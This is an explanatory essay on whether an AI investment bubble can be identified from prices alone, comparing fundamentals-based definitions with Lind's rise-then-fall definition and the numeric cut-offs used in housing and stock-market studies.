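# Can an AI investment bubble be identified from prices and spending alone?

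## What a bubble is usually taken to be, and why AI's value is disputed

Most economists use "asset bubble" to mean a price above the asset's fundamental value, which is the income its owners can expect from it, discounted for time and risk. Histories of bubbles usually begin with tulip bulbs in the seventeenth-century Netherlands and go on to the South Sea Company's shares in 1720, American stocks in 1929 and internet stocks in 2000. Economists, fund managers and former regulators now disagree about whether the shares of artificial intelligence companies and the data centres that run their models belong on the list.

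Arguments about whether AI is a bubble tend to stall on the definition of a bubble. An investor who expects AI companies to earn enormous profits in the 2030s finds today's prices reasonable, while one who expects price wars and thin margins sees a bubble, and no figure available today can prove either wrong. In his Nobel lecture, Shiller (2014) suspected that the long-running dispute between believers in efficient markets and behavioural economists came partly from the lack of a widely accepted definition of a bubble. One solution is to leave value out of the definition. In 2009 the Swedish housing economist Hans Lind proposed defining a bubble as any sharp price rise followed almost immediately by a sharp fall, whatever the cause. If that definition works, it may be possible to identify an AI bubble from prices and spending alone, without first settling what AI is worth.

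People who ask whether AI is a bubble may want to know whether anyone can recognise a bubble after the fall, recognise it during the rise, or predict the fall. Recognition is difficult even after the fall if the definition of a bubble rests on value. Barlevy, in *Economic theory and asset bubbles* (2007), points out that for each of the famous episodes, from the tulips to the 1920s stock market, economists have made a coherent case that the asset was never overvalued. A crash proves that buyers lost money, but not that they paid too much given what they could have known. Recognition during the rise is harder still, as the Chicago Fed remarked when it reported on a 2002 conference about bubbles. Prediction requires a date, or at least a probability within a stated period, and an investor who is right about overpricing can still run out of money before the price falls. Eugene Fama, the economist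 most closely associated with efficient markets, said in a 2010 interview quoted by Econlib that "most bubbles are twenty-twenty hindsight", because people honour the forecasters whose warnings came true and ignore the others.

The answer matters most to those who pay for AI. The hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, do most of the building. In *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation with the economists Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman, Krugman (2026) observed that the hyperscalers' cash flow no longer covers the cost. Private investors fund many of the AI developers, the companies that train frontier models. AI took 60% of American venture capital in 2025, according to the financial historian Edward Chancellor, who wrote the second half of Grantham's *Valuing AI* (2026). Lending has also grown quickly. Chancellor cites a Reuters report that yearly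 debt issues tied to AI and data centres rose from 166 billion dollars in 2023 to 625 billion in 2025. Some of the borrowing sits in vehicles outside the technology companies' own balance sheets. Public shareholders now fund AI too. In November 2026 Anthropic became the first major AI lab to list its shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It raised 81.3 billion dollars, against the 75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Revell (2026) wrote in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that up to a fifth of the offered shares went to retail investors.

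### Fundamental value and the bubble component

A share is a claim on future payments, and a dollar paid later is worth less than a dollar today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar paid next year is worth about 91 cents now, and a dollar paid in thirty years is worth about 6 cents. Barlevy defines fundamental value as the sum of all the asset's future dividends, each multiplied by today's price of a dollar delivered on the date of that dividend. If the dividends are uncertain, the sum is an expectation that weights each possible outcome by its probability and by how much investors value money in that outcome. Income that arrives mainly in good times, when investors already have more money, is worth less to them than income that arrives in bad times, so they discount it at a higher rate.

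A company's estimated value can depend heavily on the growth forecast. Suppose investors expect an AI developer to earn 20 billion dollars next year and pay all of it out, and they discount at r = 10%. If the income then grows at a constant rate g forever, the infinite sum simplifies to V = income / (r - g). Growth of 4% gives 20 / 0.06, or 333 billion dollars. Growth of 6% gives 500 billion, and growth of 8% gives 1,000 billion. The table also shows the income each forecast implies for the tenth year, the part of the value that comes from the first ten years, and the gap between price and value if the market prices the company at 700 billion.

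| Growth for ever | Income in year 10 (bn) | Value today (bn) | Value from the first ten years (bn) | Price of 700 bn minus value (bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 28 | 333 | 143 | 367 |
| 6% | 34 | 500 | 155 | 200 |
| 8% | 40 | 1,000 | 168 | -300 |

The optimist and the pessimist differ by only 25 billion dollars in how they value the first ten years, but by more than 640 billion in how they value the years after. A decade of accounts would show whether income had grown at 4% or 8% so far, but most of the value lies in later years, for which those accounts are only weak evidence. The discount rate matters just as much. With growth fixed at 6%, lowering the rate from 12% to 8% raises the value from 333 billion to 1,000 billion dollars, the same range as between 4% and 8% growth.

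A company cannot grow at 8% for ever, because it would eventually outgrow the economy. Analysts therefore forecast income year by year for a limited period, then add a single "terminal value" for everything later. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) gives this form of valuation for AI companies. It is more realistic but does not remove the difficulty, because when a developer spends more than it earns in its early years, the terminal value exceeds the company's total value.

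With a value in hand, a bubble is what remains of the price. Joseph Stiglitz gave the best-known verbal definition in 1990, and Wang and Chen restate it: an asset has a bubble component if its price is high today because investors expect it to be higher tomorrow, and fundamentals do not account for it. In symbols,

P = F + B,

where P is the price, F the fundamental value and B the bubble component. B can exist even among investors who make no mistakes, provided they expect it to earn the same return as anything else they might hold. Take a bubble component of 100 dollars and a required return of 10%. Investors will hold it if they expect it to be worth 110 next year. If they also see a one-in-five chance that it vanishes during the year, then it has to reach 137.50 whenever it survives, because four-fifths of 137.50 is 110. A rational bubble with a real risk of bursting thus has to grow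 very fast for as long as it lasts.

This definition differs from newspaper usage because it doesn't require the price ever to have risen sharply or ever to crash. Barlevy stresses that economists identify a bubble by what could happen to the price, not by what does happen, since nothing holds up the part above F. He gives the example of money. A banknote pays no dividend, so some economists regard its fundamental value as zero and its whole purchasing power as a bubble, which may last for centuries at a steady price.

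When investors hold different beliefs about future income, as they do about AI, F is no longer one number. Economists can still agree that an asset is overvalued if its price exceeds every trader's valuation of it, so that nobody would buy it to keep for ever. By that standard, the company in the example is not clearly overvalued at 700 billion dollars, because the investor who believes in 8% growth would still keep it. The price would have to pass 1,000 billion. Furman told Krugman that it does not take a high probability of Anthropic "taking over everything in the world" to justify its valuation. For an investor who sees a 5% chance that the company will be worth 20 trillion dollars, that chance alone justifies one trillion of the price, and Anthropic ended its first day of trading at about 1.75 trillion. An outsider may think the 5% absurd but has little evidence to refute it.

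### The joint-hypothesis problem

The deeper obstacle is that a researcher cannot test whether a price is wrong without a model of what the right price would have been. The test examines the price and the model together, so if they disagree, either may be wrong. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem, which Fama set out in 1970. *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the Nobel prize that Fama shared with Lars Peter Hansen and Robert Shiller, explains in terms of returns that a systematic departure of prices from a model "does not necessarily mean" that prices ignore available information, since the researcher may have specified the model wrongly. Fama put it more bluntly in a podcast interview, Walker's *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, arguing that nobody can say that prices reflect all information "unless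 you take a stance on what the price should be."

A sceptic who assumes 6% growth and a 10% discount rate values the 700-billion-dollar company at 500 billion and concludes that the other 200 billion is a bubble. A defender can justify the full price by raising expected growth to 7.1%, or by lowering the discount rate to 8.9% instead. No one can measure either quantity that finely for an industry this young. Later events do not settle the matter cleanly either, because if the shares do badly over the next five years, the price may have been foolish, or investors may have made a fair bet and lost.

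According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, mispricing can be identified without knowing the correct model in one case, when two assets with identical payoffs trade at different prices. Researchers have found examples, including Royal Dutch Shell stock in two different markets. No AI developer can be compared with an asset that has identical payoffs. More years of data might help, but Fama told Walker that testing a model of asset prices takes about a lifetime of data, and frontier AI companies have existed for little more than a decade.

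Denying that there is a bubble also relies on a model, so the problem does not prove that AI prices are right. Fama conceded to Walker, when discussing shares of the retailer GameStop, that enough people buying into a small company can push its price out of line, though he called such cases exceptions. Wang and Chen acknowledge that their own work on AI has the same problem, since an AI share may look expensive because the market has erred, or because the analyst left out a source of future growth or misjudged the risk. They therefore require several kinds of evidence before calling something a bubble. This guards against careless verdicts, but any measured gap between price and value still depends on the accuracy of the estimated value.

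### Verdicts on AI in 2025 and 2026

The choice of valuation measure alone can change whether a market looks like a bubble. The price-earnings ratio divides a share's price by a year's earnings per share, while the Shiller version divides it by average earnings over ten years, adjusted for inflation. In INSEAD's *Are We in an AI Bubble?*, a collection of faculty views from early 2026, Lily Fang put the Shiller ratio of the S&P 500 index at 40, close to the dot-com peak of about 45. The ordinary ratio for the same index was 29. The two differ because profits have risen so much that their ten-year average is well below the current figure. Preferring the Shiller ratio to the ordinary one therefore means betting that profits will fall back towards their past level rather than hold.

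Fang's colleagues disagreed along similar lines. Ben Charoenwong judged the market "not obviously a bubble – yet", because the earnings of the leading AI infrastructure companies had largely kept up with their share prices. Boris Vallée called the valuations of AI companies "eye-watering", given that most make no profit. The two were partly looking at different companies. Fang herself thought the bubble was in unlisted start-ups, not in the stock market.

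In a January 2026 essay, Jeremy Grantham of the investment firm GMO defines a bubble as any price more than two standard deviations above its long-term trend after inflation, and says the American stock market has been in one for a long time. He cites a study of more than 300 such episodes, in which prices in large developed stock markets always eventually fell all the way back to trend. He doesn't need to forecast the profits of AI companies because he uses the old trend as the measure of value, but the question about AI is whether that trend still applies. Grantham admits that old trends sometimes stop applying, as happened with oil after 1970 and with Indian shares. He also concedes that the American market has not yet returned to trend since its peak in December 2021, which on his account makes it unlike every earlier case. A supporter of AI would say this is because the old trend no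 longer applies.

By March 2026, anyone who judges a bubble by how stretched valuations are could say that the AI bubble had already burst, according to John Higgins, chief markets economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, quoted in *One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026). The price-earnings ratios of American technology companies had climbed for several years, then dropped from about October 2025 to their lowest since the pandemic. Software shares had fallen sharply because investors feared that AI agents would replace the products, while earnings kept rising fast at companies such as Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was up 73% from a year earlier.

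Higgins was not reassured, because he thought there might be a second bubble, of a rare kind, in the earnings themselves. A share priced at 100 dollars with earnings of 4 has a modest ratio of 25. If those earnings depend on a burst of spending that cannot last, and later halve, the buyer will have paid 50 times the lower earnings even though the price has not moved. A low ratio is therefore weak evidence against a bubble when the earnings are in doubt. AI earnings could fall in this way because one company's capital expenditure, its spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, is another company's revenue. Wang and Chen add that customers in a shortage may order twice as much as they need, which would inflate chip makers' sales until supply catches up. In September, O'Mahony (2026) raised the same worry in *The bigger risk may be an earnings bubble*, reporting that technology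 valuations had fallen even as the market rose, because earnings had grown faster than prices.

Others had started from spending. In October 2025 Bernstein and Ryan Cummings argued in the *New York Times* that the gap between what AI companies were spending and what they could plausibly earn suggested a bubble. A year later Bernstein told Krugman that it was "probably a bubble", and that the growth of borrowing had given him a new reason to worry. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, who told CNN that same month, "It's already a bubble." Krugman said he was surprisingly uncertain.

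Most of these people agree that AI works and will raise productivity, but they disagree about who will keep the money. Furman gave Krugman the sceptical case, which is that customers can easily switch between rival models, and an older model is good enough for most purposes, so nothing ties users to one supplier as Google's search engine or Facebook's network did. If so, competition will pass most of the gains to customers rather than shareholders, which Krugman thinks is roughly what happened to the big spenders of the dot-com years. Yet Furman declined to act on the argument. In April 2017 he had called Tesla a bubble, when its market value passed those of Ford and General Motors although it made fewer than 100,000 cars against their roughly ten million. That was a reasonable judgement of value, but it did not help predict the price, and the shares have since risen by about 2,000%. Furman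 said that even if they collapse one day, no likely fall would make his 2017 call correct.

Wang and Chen try to resolve the conflict by judging each layer of the industry separately. They sort the layers into four classes: a buildout, where cash flow plausibly supports large investment; a boom, where growth is fast and uncertain but fundamentals are also improving; bubble risk, where prices rise further than fundamentals justify; and a fragile bubble, which also depends on continued financing while the underlying business gets worse. The leading chip and infrastructure companies, with real revenue and high margins, may count as a buildout or a boom. Bubble risk applies to private companies whose valuations outsiders cannot check, application companies that a rival could easily copy, and data-centre projects that assume their chips will stay in heavy use for years.

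They offer a simple test for the data centres. A year's AI revenue should cover that year's share of the building cost, the running costs, and the return investors require. Suppose a company spends 100 billion dollars on computing capacity, pays 10 billion a year to run it, and must earn its investors 10% a year. The company needs 40 billion dollars of revenue in the first year if the equipment lasts five years, or about 53 billion if it lasts three. Engineers can reasonably disagree about how long a chip stays useful, and the difference between their estimates may alone decide whether the project looks profitable.

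This is the most careful of the verdicts, and it explains some of the others, since people who look at Nvidia will report different things from people who look at unprofitable start-ups. Wang and Chen base it on existing evidence; they propose statistical tests for each layer but do not run them. The layers are also less separate than the sorting suggests, because the chip makers at the sound end earn their revenue from customers further down, including those whose valuations look most doubtful.

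### The case for keeping value in the definition

The best reason to keep the concept of fundamental value, despite the disagreement over it, is that overpricing itself does harm by misdirecting capital. Barlevy illustrates this with fashion accessories. A new line comes out in small quantities, the popular items rise sharply in price, manufacturers make more, and the price falls, then falls again when tastes change. A chart of the price would look much like the Nasdaq's around 2000, yet most economists would welcome the rise and fall, because the high price correctly signaled to producers that more was wanted. An overpriced asset falsely signals that more of something is needed.

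In AI, the signal directs a great deal of money, along with engineers, chips and electricity. If the developer in the earlier example is worth 500 billion dollars but trades at 700 billion, then by selling new shares equal to a tenth of the company it raises 70 billion dollars instead of 50 billion, and the extra 20 billion pays for data centres that would not have been funded at an accurate price. This waste occurs while the price is high, whether or not a crash follows. Wang and Chen note that an overpriced market can also correct gradually, with the price staying flat until earnings catch up. A definition based only on a sharp fall would exclude such an episode and include the harmless fashion craze.

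The argument is sound as far as it goes, but in some economic models a bubble does some good. Barlevy reviews such models in *Bridging Between Policymakers' and Economists' Views on Bubbles* (2018). For instance, productive entrepreneurs who cannot borrow enough may raise money by selling an overpriced asset. Investors can also overpay for infrastructure that society is later glad to have, as happened with railways. The larger difficulty is practical, because establishing that long-lived assets are overpriced requires measuring their fundamental value, which Barlevy calls "essentially impossible". He also observes that policymakers seem to worry more about what happens when the price collapses than about distortions while it is high. For a supervisor deciding how much AI debt banks can safely hold, the size and speed of a possible fall matter more than whether the peak price was justified.

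## Lind's definition: a sharp rise followed at once by a sharp fall

A supervisor who worries mainly about the size of a crash needs a definition of a bubble that includes the crash. In *Price bubbles in housing markets*, Lind (2009) proposed that there is a bubble if the real (inflation-adjusted) price of an asset "first increases dramatically over a period of several months or ..." and then "almost immediately falls dramatically". Lind wrote about houses, but the wording covers any asset. The definition doesn't specify why the price moved or what it should have been. According to *What is a housing bubble?* (Oust and Hrafnkelsson, 2017), Lind wanted an "anti-Stiglitz" definition, because Stiglitz's definition depends on whether fundamentals justify the price.

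### Why Lind leaves value out

Lind mainly objects that the word "fundamentals" is vague. Suppose mortgage rates halve and house prices double. An economist who counts the interest rate as a fundamental sees no bubble, while one who counts only incomes, population and building costs sees a large one. They can agree on every figure and still disagree about the bubble, because the usual definition does not specify which causes count as fundamentals. Defenders of that definition can point to Barlevy's exact definition of fundamental value, but nobody can measure the value it defines, so it does not help anyone decide whether a particular market was in a bubble.

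Lind also objects that the usual definition mixes description with explanation. Stiglitz's version describes a high price and attributes it to investors' hopes of selling for more. A researcher who adopts it has to know why prices rose before saying that a bubble occurred, and cannot then study the causes of bubbles with an open mind, because the definition already includes part of the answer. Economic historians have found it useful to separate the two. *The Bubble Triangle*, the opening chapter of Quinn and Turner's *Boom and Bust* (2020), defines a bubble as a steep rise in price followed by a steep fall. Quinn and Turner like this definition because it makes no claim about causes, which leaves them free to investigate them.

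Finally, Stiglitz's definition does not require the price to fall. A price can satisfy it for centuries without dropping, as with the banknotes in Barlevy's example, whereas Lind wants "bubble" to cover both the rise and the fall.

Lind concludes that the path of prices should settle whether a bubble occurred, and that why it occurred is a separate question. One can accept this without believing that markets are irrational. Bordo and Jeanne (2002) make a similar argument about central banks in *Boom-Busts in Asset Prices, Economic Instability, and Monetary Policy*. An abrupt reversal can hurt banks and borrowers even in a perfectly efficient market, so a central bank has to judge the risk of a reversal whatever its cause. Lind's point about the fall is the easiest to dispute, because it assumes that a bubble is an episode rather than a condition. Someone who uses the word to mean overpricing,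 because overpricing wastes capital, will see no fault in a definition that omits the fall.

A drawback of Lind's definition is that nobody can observe that a price is in a bubble while it is still rising, because the fall is part of what makes it a bubble. Saying that rising AI shares are in a bubble therefore amounts to forecasting that a sharp fall will soon follow, except that a forecaster may give a probability without a date. Quinn and Turner accept this consequence and write that certainty comes only after the event.

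### Warning signs

Lind also wanted a way to judge, while prices were still rising, whether a dramatic rise would end in a dramatic fall. He argued that a bubble always results from several factors acting together, and he drew up a list of indicators based on those factors. He regarded the list as preliminary and in need of testing.

| Area | Warning sign in a housing market | Does it rely on a view of the right price? |
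|---|---|---|
| Interest costs | Interest payments rise relative to income, or would do so at historical interest rates | Yes, if it uses historical rates |
| Supply | Builders can easily add more homes | Yes |
| Expectations | Buyers expect prices to keep rising or to settle far above the historical trend, and see almost no risk over three to five years | Partly |
| Buyers' risk-taking | People buy earlier in life, choose riskier loans and repay less of the debt | No |
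| Lending | Banks do not reduce the share of the price they lend as prices rise, and relax their credit checks | No |
| Speculation | More buyers than usual plan to resell soon | No |

Lind's definition includes none of these signs. Under it, a doubling of house prices is a bubble if prices then halve, but not if they stay up, whether all or none of the signs were present.

Some of the indicators still depend on judgements about fundamental value. Suppose the typical mortgage grows from 200,000 to 400,000 dollars while the interest rate falls from 6% to 3%. Yearly interest stays at 12,000 dollars, but the indicator uses the historical rate of 6%, at which interest would have doubled to 24,000, so it gives a warning. The warning is right only if rates go back up, so it depends on the kind of guess about interest rates that makes fundamental value hard to agree on. The supply indicator assumes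 that where builders can add homes easily, prices will return towards the cost of building, and that cost is a common estimate of fundamental value.

A judgement about what an asset is worth does less harm in a warning sign than in a definition. If researchers identify past bubbles from prices alone, they can test any warning sign against that record and drop it if it performs badly. Bourassa, Hoesli and Oikarinen (2019), in *Measuring house price bubbles*, ran a related comparison in six metropolitan housing markets in three countries. They concluded that a simple ratio of price to rent is reliable both in hindsight and while a bubble is forming. However, they identified the true bubbles with a model that values a home by its future earnings, so they showed that one measure of value agrees with another. The paper labels the rival approaches "Stiglitz" and "Lind", and classes only the methods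 based on how fast prices grow as Lind's.

### Putting numbers on "dramatic"

Anyone who applies the definition has to decide how large a price movement counts as dramatic. Oust and Hrafnkelsson report that, for housing, Lind suggested the real price should at least double in five years, or rise by at least 50% in three, and then fall by 50%. The fall should start within one or two years of the peak. Prices need not return to their starting level, because Lind considered a halving dramatic even after a much larger rise.

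Oust and Hrafnkelsson found these numbers too strict, because requiring a 50% fall left only five bubbles in their two datasets, one of them during the Second World War. They lowered the cut-offs and defined two sizes of housing bubble. A large one needs a real price rise of at least 50% in five years or 35% in three, followed by a fall of at least 35%. A small one needs a rise of at least 35% in five years or 20% in three, followed by a fall of at least 20%. They reason that a rise is dramatic only if a return to the old level would be a dramatic fall. A price that rises from 100 to 150 must fall by a third to return to 100, so a 35% fall slightly more than cancels a 50% rise.

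Their main dataset contains quarterly real house prices for 20 OECD countries from 1970 to 2015. An algorithm first marks the peaks and troughs. A quarter is a peak if its price is higher than in each of the six quarters before it and the six after it. Peaks and troughs must alternate, with at least six quarters between them. Oust and Hrafnkelsson then measured the rise before each peak and the fall to the next trough. Of 74 peaks, they classed 9 as large bubbles, 16 as small bubbles and 49 as neither. That is about one large bubble per country per century. In the large bubbles, prices rose by an average of 62% in the last five years before the peak, then fell by 45% over almost six years. After the 49 peaks that were not bubbles, the average fall was 13%.

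The gap between 45% and 13% is partly because the rule selects for large falls. Oust and Hrafnkelsson also chose the cut-offs so that the rule would include episodes that people already regarded as bubbles, such as the American, Irish and Spanish housing booms of the 2000s. The rule therefore cannot provide independent evidence that those episodes were bubbles, but researchers can use it to apply the same standard to less famous cases.

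Oust and Hrafnkelsson interpret "almost immediately" loosely, because they set no separate time limit on the fall. Japanese house prices peaked at the end of 1990 and fell 49.5% by 2009. They fell only 17% in the first five years, less than the cut-off for even a small bubble, but Oust and Hrafnkelsson still count the episode as a bubble. Inflation can also produce much of the fall. If the cash price of a house stays flat while consumer prices rise by 55%, the real price drops by 35%. Oust and Hrafnkelsson found that cash prices fell little or not at all after the British peak of 1973 and the New Zealand peak of 1974. This matters to a bank because a borrower owes a fixed sum in cash, so a house that keeps its cash price still covers the loan.

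They also tested whether the rise alone can warn of a bubble. Their signal appears when average annual price growth over three years is above 10% and higher than the average over five years. It appeared in 28 of the 74 upswings, of which 15 ended in a bubble of either size and 13 did not. A steep and accelerating rise increased the chance of a bubble from about a third to just over a half. In the 13 false alarms, the signal first appeared about four years before the peak on average, so a buyer who held off because of it would have missed years of gains.

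### Cases close to the line

A small change in the rule can change the classification of the American housing boom. Real prices rose 54.1% in the five years to their peak in early 2006, then fell 39.6% by the end of 2011. That counts as a large bubble, but a 40% cut-off for the fall would exclude it by less than half a percentage point, even though a global financial crisis followed. The classification also depends on the data. In Oust and Hrafnkelsson's other dataset, which has annual prices for six countries and two cities, the same boom is only a small bubble because the measured rise is below both cut-offs for a large one.

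| Peak | Data | Rise in five years | Rise in three years | Fall to trough | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2006 | Quarterly | 54.1% | 35.4% | 39.6% | Large |
| United States, 2006 | Annual | 46.2% | 29.8% | 35.1% | Small |
| Spain, 1991 | Quarterly | 102.4% | 34.2% | 21.2% | Small |
| Ireland, 2007 | Quarterly | 52.9% | 30.5% | 53.6% | Large |

Spanish prices rose by 102.4% in the five years before their 1991 peak, almost twice as much as American ones, but Spain counts as a small bubble because prices then fell by only 21.2%. With a cut-off of 25%, it would not count at all. Even after the fall, Spanish prices were about 60% higher than they had been five years before the peak, while the same calculation for the United States leaves prices about 7% lower. It is reasonable to doubt that both should be called bubbles.

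Ireland would fail Lind's original thresholds for a different reason. Its prices more than tripled over fourteen years and then more than halved, but they never rose fast enough at the end to double in five years or gain 50% in three. Of the nine large bubbles in the quarterly data, only the Dutch one of 1978 and the Finnish one of 1989 meet all of Lind's thresholds. A minor revision of the rule or the data can change whether an episode is labeled a bubble, so anyone who uses the label should also report the rise and the fall.

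### Cut-offs for shares

Researchers who study shares usually require much larger price movements. Quinn and Turner's rule is a rise of at least 100% in less than three years, followed by a fall of at least 50% within three years. The rise and fall can be confined to one industry, which suits a technology boom. They add a condition unrelated to prices, that promoters floated new companies or securities during the boom. Their list of twelve major bubbles, which begins in 1719, therefore leaves out the Dutch tulip mania, in which bulb prices fell by 90% but nobody floated a company. It also omits the Nordic property booms of the 1980s, two of which Oust and Hrafnkelsson class as large bubbles. Yet it includes the subprime housing bubble of the 2000s, although American house prices rose only about 35% in three years, far less than the rule requires.

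Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, applied a purely price-based rule to stock markets around the world. He defined a boom as a doubling in real terms, within one calendar year or over three, and a crash as a halving, in the next year or over the next five. He chose the three-year version to capture the American booms of the 1920s and 1990s, much as Oust and Hrafnkelsson fitted their rule to famous housing booms.

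A more recent rule ties the required fall to the size of the rise. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, set aside the definition based on fundamental value because testing it requires a valuation model. For the whole American market, they count a bubble when a crash erases the entire gain of the boom, and they try several sizes of boom. For single industries, they return to requiring that prices double in twelve months and then halve in the next twelve.

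| Source | Asset | Rise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lind | Houses | 100% in five years or 50% in three | 50%, starting within one or two years of the peak |
| Oust and Hrafnkelsson, large bubble | Houses | 50% in five years or 35% in three | 35% |
| Quinn and Turner | Mainly shares | 100% in under three years | 50% within three years |
| Goetzmann | National stock markets | 100% in one year or in three | 50% in one year or over five |
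| Goetzmann and colleagues | The American stock market | Several sizes, including 50% and 100% in three years | The whole gain, within one, three or five years |
| Goetzmann and colleagues | American industries | 100% in one year | 50% in the next year |

Suppose a share index climbs from 100 to 190 in three years and falls to 95 in the next two. It has lost half its peak value, but Quinn and Turner would not count this as a bubble because the index never doubled. Goetzmann and colleagues would count it at their 50% threshold because the crash erased the whole gain. But requiring the fall to erase the rise can also exclude large crashes. If a price goes from 100 to 500 and then falls to 150, it has lost 70%, but the rule for the American market excludes it because part of the gain remains.

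### Scaling the cut-offs by volatility

The housing cut-offs would wrongly identify bubbles in many ordinary periods of stock-market history, because share prices normally fluctuate much more than house prices. Bordo and Jeanne measured both in 15 rich countries from 1970 to around 2000. Real house prices grew by an average of 1.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points. Real share prices grew by 2.9% a year, with a standard deviation of 13.6 points. A rise of 50% in five years is a little over 8% a year. House prices rarely grow that fast for five years, but 8% is well within the normal range for shares in a single year.

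One remedy is to set separate cut-offs by hand. In a study published in 2003, the International Monetary Fund required a fall of more than 14% for a bust in house prices but more than 37% for one in share prices, as the Sun Journal reported. Bordo and Jeanne instead calculate the cut-offs from volatility. Let *m* be the average yearly growth of the asset's real price and *v* its volatility, with growth measured in logarithms. There is a boom if average growth over three years is above

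*m* + 1.3*v*,

and a bust if it is below *m* − 1.3*v*. A boom and a bust form a single episode if the bust starts no later than a year after the boom ends. For houses, the boom threshold is 1.1 + 1.3 × 5.8, or about 8.6% a year, which compounds to 30% over three years. The table converts the other thresholds in the same way and adds an imaginary company whose shares have the same average growth as the market but a volatility of 40 points.

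| Asset | Volatility | Three-year rise for a boom | Three-year fall for a bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | 5.8 points | 30% | 18% |
| Share indexes | 13.6 points | 85% | 36% |
| Imaginary single company | 40 points | 419% | 77% |

By this measure, a 30% rise in house prices is as unusual as an 85% rise in a share index. The calculated falls are also close to those the IMF set by hand.

The multiplier 1.3 is still a matter of judgement. Bordo and Jeanne chose it to pick out the notorious episodes without too many spurious ones. Lowering it to 1.0 raises the number of boom-and-bust episodes from 10 to 16 for property and from 3 to 5 for shares. The estimate of volatility matters just as much. In Goetzmann's data on 21 long-established stock markets, measured in dollars with dividends included, the typical volatility is 26 points, not 13.6. Putting 26 into the formula with the same average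 growth raises the boom threshold for a share index from 85% to about 200%.

Fixed cut-offs have the opposite fault. They tend to select the most volatile assets, so they can label an industry a bubble when it is merely volatile. Goetzmann expected most of his booms and crashes to come from the more volatile of his two groups of markets, and his one-year rule picked out cases such as Germany in 1940 and Argentina in 1979. Goetzmann and colleagues found that American industries that have just doubled in a year are more likely than others to halve, but also more likely to double again.

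Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015), in *Leveraged Bubbles*, combine the two approaches in a study of houses and shares in 17 countries. They scale the rise, requiring the price to be more than one standard deviation above its trend in that country, but use a fixed fall of 15% within three years for both houses and shares. They require a fall so that they don't count rises that improving fundamentals later justified. A fall of 15% is serious for houses but fairly common for shares, so shares meet this second condition much more easily.

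Scaling shows how unusual a movement is for a given asset, but not how much damage it does. The imaginary company's share price could quadruple in three years and then fall 70% without reaching either threshold. Shareholders would still bear that loss, and a bank that had lent against the shares would probably lose money too. A lender may therefore prefer a fixed cut-off, while someone comparing AI shares with houses needs a scaled one. Scaling also requires a long price record. A newly listed company lacks one, so anyone scaling a cut-off for its shares has to use the volatility of older companies.

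## Cases where the price path and the judgement of value disagree

A rule about prices will sometimes conflict with a judgement about value, however carefully anyone sets the cut-offs, because an asset can be overpriced and never crash, or crash without having been overpriced. Some of these conflicts expose faults in Lind's definition. Others only show that people use "bubble" for both a price pattern and a mistake about value.

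| Case | Path-based definition | Fundamentals-based definition |
|---|---|---|
| An overpriced asset whose price stays flat until its income catches up | No bubble | Bubble |
| Japanese houses, whose prices took more than 18 years to halve | Depends on what "almost immediately" means | Bubble if the 1990 price was above value |
| Technology shares that soar and crash although investors make no mistake | Bubble | No bubble |
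| A boom that ends in a war, a rise in interest rates or a new law | Bubble | No bubble if buyers had judged the risk correctly |
| Amazon, whose shares fell 95% and later far exceeded their old peak | Bubble | Disputed |

### Overpricing that ends without a crash

Suppose an AI developer worth $500 billion trades at $700 billion, and its price then stays flat while its income grows at 6% a year. Its value catches up with the price in just under six years. The owners never see the price fall, but their payouts give them a return of only a little over 3% a year when they required 10%. This was a bubble for nearly six years on a fundamentals-based definition, but not on Lind's, since even with inflation at 3% a year the real price would drop by only about 16%.

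Overpricing without a large fall in prices may also be common in housing. Oust and Hrafnkelsson do not class 49 of the house price peaks they study as bubbles, and five years after those peaks, real prices were on average only 2.9% lower. Some of those markets were probably overpriced, but the price record cannot show which.

A defender of Lind can reply that "overpricing" is already a good name for this. Oust and Hrafnkelsson use the word that way and accept that an asset can be overpriced without being in a bubble. They also write that there cannot be a bubble without overpricing. That is harder to defend, because their rule uses only prices and does not test for overpricing. Anyone who follows Lind consistently should drop that claim.

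The reply does leave out Barlevy's point that an overpriced asset can be at risk of crashing even if it never crashes. A list of bubbles that fit Lind's definition would miss such an asset, just as a list of accidents misses the drunk driver who gets home safely. Someone who wants to know how often markets are in danger therefore needs more than that list.

### Japanese houses after 1990

Japanese house prices fell by about as much as Finnish prices had after 1989, but took almost three times as long. The table uses Oust and Hrafnkelsson's quarterly data.

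| Peak | Fall after one year | After three years | After five years | At the trough | Years to the trough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 1989 | 11.9% | 41.0% | 46.0% | 50.5% | 6.5 |
| Spain, 2007 | 4.5% | 14.1% | 36.0% | 45.5% | 6.75 |
| Japan, 1990 | 3.3% | 14.3% | 17.3% | 49.5% | 18.5 |

The Japanese decline was gradual throughout, averaging about 3.6% a year, with almost the same rate in the first five years as in the thirteen and a half that followed. The algorithm treats it as one fall because prices never recovered for long enough to form a new trough and peak. A slow decline can therefore keep adding to the total indefinitely, while a sustained rally would have split this one into two smaller falls.

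Whether Japan fits Lind's definition depends on what has to happen "almost immediately". If prices only have to start falling within the one to two years Lind allows after the peak, Japan easily qualifies. But Lind wrote that the price almost immediately "falls dramatically", which suggests that the large fall itself should come soon. Japan does not qualify on that reading, and Oust and Hrafnkelsson describe it as an exception.

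A time limit would settle the matter without reference to value. If the required fall had to happen within five years, only two of the 25 bubbles in the quarterly data would change class. Japan in 1990 would no longer count as a bubble, and New Zealand in 1974 would go from large to small. A three-year limit would change many more. Only three of the nine large bubbles would remain large, and Spain in 2007 would not count even as a small one. After three years Spanish prices had fallen no further than Japanese prices had at the same stage, so nobody could have told from the size of the fall which country's prices would collapse quickly.

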